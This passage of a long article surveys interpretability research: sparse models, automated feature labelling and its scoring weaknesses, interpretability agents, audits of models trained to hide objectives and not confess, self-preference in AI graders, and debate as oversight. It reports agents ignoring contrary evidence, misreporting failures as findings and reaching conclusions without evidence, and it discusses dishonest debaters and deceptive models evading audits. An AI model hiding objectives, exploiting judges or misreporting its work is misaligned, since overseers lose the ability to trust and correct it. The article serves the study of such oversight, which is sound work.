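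| Known failures | More errors when both names appear twice |
| How it combines with other parts | Backup heads take over if someone removes it |

The row about testing matters because a claim can be true under one kind of ablation and false under another. Somani therefore treats the list of prompts, the possible answers and the ablation method as parts of the claim.

Filling in such a table for every part of a model would be an enormous job, and it would be hard to plan in advance. The organizers of a formalization project usually start with a proof on paper, so they can state most of the lemmas before anyone begins. Nobody has the equivalent for a model, so researchers would have to write the blueprint as they went along and change how they divided the model whenever a division turned out to be wrong.

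### Building models that come apart more easily

Researchers can train a model to have fewer connections instead of looking for boundaries in an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models that predict Python code, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

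They chose 20 simple tasks and removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on each. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit decides whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
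2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

The number of connections leading out of a circuit affects how easily the work can be divided. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections in total, so a person could check them all. A circuit that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

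Researchers used the explanation of the bracket circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. The circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the model tended to close nested lists wrongly when they were long.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes this as a challenge. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In early tests, they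 trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, and only some did on the third. But the method of finding circuits can produce ones that the model doesn't use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Removing parts of the model left a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

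In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the opposite of the second person's gender. Many circuits apparently did this, because they failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences. Drori attributes the failures to the search for circuits, not to sparse training itself. Some of the circuits may also be small because Drori used zero ablation, since mean ablation usually gave larger ones.

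Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task. They take one weight at a time, set it to zero, and see where the model's predictions change. An AI model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is `import` or `from`", and they test the rule on new text. Anyone could take a batch of weights and do this without consulting other people. The rules held up for the following shares of nonzero weights:

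| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
| --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another ordinary model | 0.4% |

A rule specifies when a weight matters but not what it contributes, and nobody has shown how to combine thousands of such rules into an account of the model. The method also can't express rules that depend on meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so the true shares may be higher.

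In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Each MLP layer in their small story-writing model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output at a time. They looked for circuits behind 15 individual predictions and, for 14 of them, found circuits with at most 50 neurons and a median of 12. An ordinary model with an eighth as many neurons predicted text equally well, so this method also needs more neurons for the same performance, though they found that a moderate increase in width could make up for much stricter limits on activity.

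Because the neurons in this model are fairly easy to interpret, Korznikov and colleagues could check whether replacement networks find them. They compared each real neuron's output direction with the closest direction in the replacement network, scoring a perfect match as 1. Transcoders averaged 0.71 and sparse autoencoders 0.47. They had given both methods the right number of neurons and the right limit on activity, which nobody would know for an ordinary model.

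### Closed models and old maps

All 40 models on Neuronpedia have weights that anyone can download. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so those models are missing, and outsiders can only try the same methods on other models. Lin and colleagues describe a draft replication in which a student of interpretability tested an Anthropic finding about emotion concepts on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Such a test can show whether other models have similar representations, but not whether the original claim about Anthropic's model was right. By contrast, someone who doubts a published Lean proof can download the file and check it.

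The other practical problem is that developers keep replacing their models. Neuronpedia has separate sets of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The label for feature 5,000 in one set can't be reused for feature 5,000 in another, so someone has to label the features again for each generation.

Less may change when a developer turns a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each sparse autoencoder for a base model has a version that Google DeepMind adjusted for the chat model. This suggests that the original features are a useful starting point but don't fit the chat model well enough. Neuronpedia users can compare a feature from each version side by side, but have to judge for themselves whether the two mean the same thing.

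Knowledge of a mechanism may last longer than a list of features. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists in the input would confuse their sparse model, and found that they also confuse ordinary models of similar ability. This evidence comes from one failure on one simple task, and ordinary models might fail for a different reason.

Formal proofs also need maintenance, as Anthropic found when it moved its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to a newer version of Lean. But Lean reported which files no longer worked. When a new model comes out, interpretability claims get no comparable check unless someone has kept the tests and reruns them.

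### How people mapped a fly's brain

Biologists have already divided the study of one large network among many people. FlyWire is a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 130 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* describes how software traced the neurons through a series of electron microscope images and people then corrected its mistakes in an online system. At first, fruit fly laboratories mostly corrected the neurons they wanted to study. Later, central teams at Princeton and Cambridge corrected most of the remaining neurons, with help from volunteers around the world.

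This solved a problem that an interpretability project would also have. People choose the parts that interest them, so somebody has to take responsibility for the rest.

The organizers checked the corrections. The preprint of *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that experts tried to further improve 826 finished neurons from the central brain and measured how much of each neuron's volume changed. The team also compared its map with the hemibrain, a separate map of part of a fly's brain. Automatic detection of synapses makes mistakes too, so researchers often ignore connections with fewer than five synapses. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* cites an estimate that about 95% of the remaining connections are correct.

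FlyWire also publishes numbered versions of the map. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* uses version 630, which has 127,978 neurons, and explains why the 11,277 neurons added by version 783 should not change its results much. Readers can check this by repeating the analysis on the newer version.

A fly's neurons are physical objects with clear edges, which features in a language model lack. This was a great advantage in dividing the work. Two people can look at the same images and usually agree on whether a branch belongs to a cell, and correcting one neuron leaves most of the others unchanged.

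The map also shows only which neurons connect and by how many synapses, not what the fly computes with them. Interpretability researchers ask the harder question of what a network computes. If a language model has open weights, they have a complete and exact wiring map as soon as they download the file. Wang and colleagues had that map of GPT-2 small and still needed a long series of experiments to work out how the model chooses between Mary and John.

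## Can people rely on explanations that AI systems write?

Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, so mathematicians can accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust. No program does this for explanations of a model. If an AI system writes "this feature responds to Portuguese text" about a feature that responds to something else, the sentence looks as plausible as a true one. Someone has to work out what the explanation predicts and test that prediction.

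People need to be able to check AI-written explanations with little effort, because AI systems write so many of them. Neuronpedia alone has far too many features for people to label by hand.

### Labelling a feature and scoring the label

OpenAI introduced the usual method in 2023, with GPT-4 doing the work:

1. Collect the texts on which a feature is most active and show them to a model, the explainer, which writes a short label.
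2. Give the label to another model, the scorer, along with texts the explainer has not seen.
3. Have the scorer predict how active the feature is on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) calls this simulation scoring and also describes two simpler methods. In detection, the scorer decides only whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, it judges whether the feature is active on marked tokens in the text. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), EleutherAI's Delphi system cut the cost of scoring about 150-fold by using detection and open models.

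Like a proof check, these scores don't require anyone to trust the explainer, because the real activations come from the model under study. But a wrong label can still pass. Suppose a feature is active only on Portuguese, and the test uses ten Portuguese texts and ten random texts that happen to be in English. The label "text that is not in English" would get a perfect detection score. The test would need a text in another language, such as Spanish, to expose the error.

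*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) states the problem as a small theorem. If two features are active on the same test texts and have the same label, detection gives them the same score, so the score doesn't show whether the label picks out one feature or describes a whole cluster. An explainer rewarded for high scores will therefore tend to write generic labels.

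A scorer may not need the label to answer correctly. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, the number of marked tokens often revealed the answer. On 500 features Chen had set aside, a simple rule based only on the marks was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the AI scorers. Both figures weight the two possible answers equally. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a label is good, though the result doesn't show that the AI scorers used the shortcut. The labels still contained some information. On ordinary text without such clues, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.33 on average when it had the right label, and at 0.01 when the labels were shuffled.

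Other tests catch different mistakes. In one, described in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a model writes new texts from the label and researchers check whether the feature responds. The label "text that is not in English" would do badly on this test, since a model might write French. Another test amplifies the feature and checks whether what the model writes next fits the label. This second test is closer to the ablation tests researchers use on circuits, because it depends on what the feature does.

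People can also review the labels, and *DECODE* (2026) is a tool that helps them find doubtful ones. Its users look at the texts that activate a feature and decide what those texts have in common before reading the AI-written labels. The order matters because someone who has already read the label "text that is not in English" might look at ten Portuguese sentences and accept it, even though the feature may respond only to Portuguese.

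### Agents that repeat published studies

Besides writing labels, AI agents can now form a hypothesis about part of a model, write code to test it, read the results and try again. An obvious way to check how well they do this is to give them a circuit that people have already explained.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compared an AI agent's explanations with published ones for six circuits, including the name circuit in GPT-2 small. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time, with about 14 tool calls for each, and its explanations often matched the published ones. But a version that received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments did about as well.

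When asked, Claude could also list the name circuit's heads and their jobs from memory, though it never mentioned this while working on the task. To test how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers scrambled its experimental results by varying amounts. Its accuracy fell substantially once the results were more than 70% noise, so it was using the evidence to some extent. Noise below that level made little difference, perhaps because the agent could still detect the pattern or because it remembered the answer.

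The published answers were not always reliable either. Earlier work had labelled one head in another model, Pythia-160M, a "previous token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A grader that went by the published answer would have marked the agent wrong.

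They therefore tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. By this standard, an agent's grouping of heads is good if swaps within a group do less damage than swaps between groups. On the name circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. The test doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, but it checks only the grouping, so an agent could put the three name movers together and still be wrong about what they do.

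### Circuits with a known answer

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided both problems by using 84 small transformers that researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as sorting a list or counting a letter. An agent receives a circuit and some examples of its input and output. It has to say what each component does, assign each component one of five types, and work out what task the circuit performs. It can test and revise each hypothesis up to three times.

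| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of component correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because 72 of the 163 components belong to one type. An agent that always chose that type would be right 44% of the time.

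The three stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's tests often covered only part of the hypothesis, though its code nearly always ran. In one case, an agent proposed that a component detected spam by combining information from several earlier words, then planned an experiment that did not test whether the component combined information.

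An agent can also get the right answer without evidence. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Claude still identified 65% of the tasks. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without telling it what procedure to follow. It identified as many tasks as their own agent with the same underlying model, but it intervened in the network in only 15 cases. In four of the others, it never loaded the network and guessed from the examples. Someone who read only the final explanations might not notice that some lacked evidence.

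AI models graded the descriptions and the tasks, so Khan and colleagues had two people grade 68 of the descriptions without knowing which agent had written them. The two people agreed closely with each other and fairly closely with the AI graders. This agreement is good evidence for the scores in the table, at least on circuits this small.

### Finding a feature for a concept

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as cats or text in Portuguese. For each concept, an agent had to find the best match among 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. It could write its own texts and see which features responded. Tan and colleagues then compared its choice with a feature chosen by experts.

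The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, and the experts' features scored 85.6. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that were active on the right texts and inactive on the wrong ones. They were much worse at finding features that changed what the model wrote when amplified, where the best agent scored 31 and the experts 58.

Some of the agents' work was careful. Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats, tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and rejected it because it was detecting the letters "cat". But when the same model looked for a Portuguese feature, it designed a good experiment and then ignored the result, choosing a feature with an activation of 3.8 on its Portuguese sentence and 4.5 on the English translation. Another agent, GLM-5.2, was looking for a clinical symptoms feature and chose one that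 was highly active on a medical history with no symptoms in it. In its report, it dismissed this activation as negligible.

Agents make such mistakes outside interpretability too. When the research group Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment, the agent set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

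These errors are fairly easy to catch if the agent hands over its data. A short program could have rejected the Portuguese feature by comparing 3.8 with 4.5. The errors are much harder to catch from a fluent summary, so anyone relying on an agent's report should also have the measurements and code. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) includes code and data in its evaluation of interpretability research.

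Some systems assign the checking to a second agent. *Mechanist* (2026) runs whole studies with separate agents for proposing hypotheses, running experiments, verifying the evidence and revising. In its four case studies, every agent was Claude Opus 4.7. A fresh copy of a model may well catch a careless mistake, but it is likely to share the original's misconceptions, just as lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel it was modelled on.

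### Looking for something planted

An auditor checking whether a model is safe usually doesn't have a particular circuit or concept in mind. Researchers study this harder problem by planting something in a model and having other people look for it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward models (the automated graders used in training) even where they graded badly. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose odd behaviour, and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Interpretability tools were of some use, but the experiment doesn't show how much,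 because every team that had the weights also had the training data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured each tool's contribution separately. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then talked to each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The agent repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

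The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target. It had another AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders helped little. Changing the target's activations to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

The interpretability tools are not the only cause of this. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal useful evidence and still not help the agent, because the agent might rarely use the tool, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or miss what the evidence implied. A stronger agent or a person might do better with the same tools.

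### Are planted answers like natural ones?

The results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. They trained some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models trained on documents, but gave only modest gains on those trained on conversations. Tools that look inside the model raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, which was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. These tools made almost no difference to the agent's success rate on the models trained on conversations.

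Marks and colleagues had also used documents to plant their objective, so their teams may have had an easier target than an auditor would usually face. Sheshadri and colleagues mention earlier work in which simple interpretability techniques could recover the content of such documents from a model's activations. A real model that picked up a bad habit gradually, over all of its training, might contain no similar trace.

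Tests on artificial circuits may also overstate the agents' ability. Khan and colleagues tried their agent on a circuit that Llama 3 8B had learned naturally for adding three numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the best descriptions of the artificial circuits, but it got seven of this circuit's ten components wrong, often because it mistook activity that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right. This is only one circuit, but it suggests that a good score on artificial circuits does not always carry over to natural ones.

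Planted and natural problems also differ in a way that better training methods can't remove. Whoever plants a behaviour can describe it in a sentence, so a grader can recognize a correct guess. A natural problem might not have a name yet, and an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether there was nothing to find. Planted behaviours are still the best way to discover that a method fails. If an agent can't find planted secret loyalties, its report that a new model has none is very weak evidence.

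### When the grader is also an AI

Most of these studies used AI models to grade at least some of the results, which would be a problem if the graders favoured AI-written work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

There is evidence that models favour their own output, and this bias may not shrink as models become more capable. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more biased.

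Explanations of models are especially exposed to this bias, because good and bad ones can read equally well. Khan and colleagues sensibly used two graders from different companies, kept the lower of the two scores, and compared a sample with human grades. Replacing the grader with a measurement, where possible, is safer still. For example, researchers can measure whether a feature is active on a sentence without relying on a model's judgment.

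### Debate

Some claims are too complicated for a person to judge and can't be settled by a single measurement. For such claims, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. The judge doesn't need to follow the whole argument, only the point where the two sides finally disagree.

For example, suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. Each debater has to give a subtotal for each half of the list. If the totals differ, at least one pair of subtotals must differ too, so the judge picks that half and asks again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. A debater who lied about the total will have had to lie about that number too.

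Debaters who disagreed about the name circuit could similarly narrow their dispute to whether a particular head attends to "Mary" in a particular sentence. A researcher could then run the model to check. But unlike a sum, which is either right or wrong, most explanations of a model are right on some inputs and wrong on others. One exception would not settle whether an explanation is good enough, and a dishonest debater could steer the dispute towards an unusual sentence.

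The theory behind debate is encouraging but makes strong assumptions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the original result: with optimal play, a judge with limited computing time can get right answers to any question in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters don't play optimally. A dishonest one might offer a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. Later work proposes ways around this. The judge also has to be right about the last step, and debaters can learn to exploit a judge's predictable mistakes.

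Experiments so far have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised the share of right answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

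The improvement is real but modest, since random guessing would score 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, a lone dissenter switched to the majority's answer more often when the dissenter was right than when it was wrong.

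Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, but without that advantage it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. When researchers trained debaters to win over a weaker AI judge, accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways to oversee a stronger system. Debate did best, but all four worked less well as the gap in ability between overseer and system grew.

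Reading one agent's report is much like listening to a single adviser, so these experiments bear on how people use AI-written explanations now, even though none of them was about the inside of a model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people questioned a single adviser, many of their errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. A second agent with a reason to object might at least bring up that evidence.

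### A model that teaches people about itself

In all of this work, one AI system examines either another system or an argument about something else. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed asking the model to explain itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic interpretability as a conversation in which a model actively helps a person understand it. The model keeps track of what the person knows and adjusts its explanations to fit.

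Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples. In one, a chess-playing system identifies which positions a strong player struggles with, then sets puzzles that gradually introduce an idea no human player has had. In another, researchers change a model's activations while talking to it and ask it to explain the effects, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. Kim and colleagues think this might help expose a deceptive model, because the model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see inside it.

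Kim and colleagues' method of learning about a model by conversing with it relies on the model's cooperation, so they recommend other kinds of interpretability for high-stakes uses where a model may be deceptive. Conversation is also an inefficient way to get a complete explanation, and it might miss important behaviour. Even a cooperative model may be unable to explain its own behaviour. They compare it to a native speaker who speaks fluently but can't explain the grammar. The conversations are also hard to evaluate, because they depend on the person as well as the model, and no two people will ask the same questions.

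One suggested test of a model's explanations is whether they help a person predict its behavior better. Suppose a model rates answers to questions, and after talking to it someone concludes that it gives flowery language higher ratings. They can predict its ratings of new answers and compare them with the real ones. The test works even if the model explains itself badly or dishonestly, since a false explanation would lead to bad predictions. But it covers only what the person thought to predict, so a model could explain a great deal about how it rates prose while still hiding other things.
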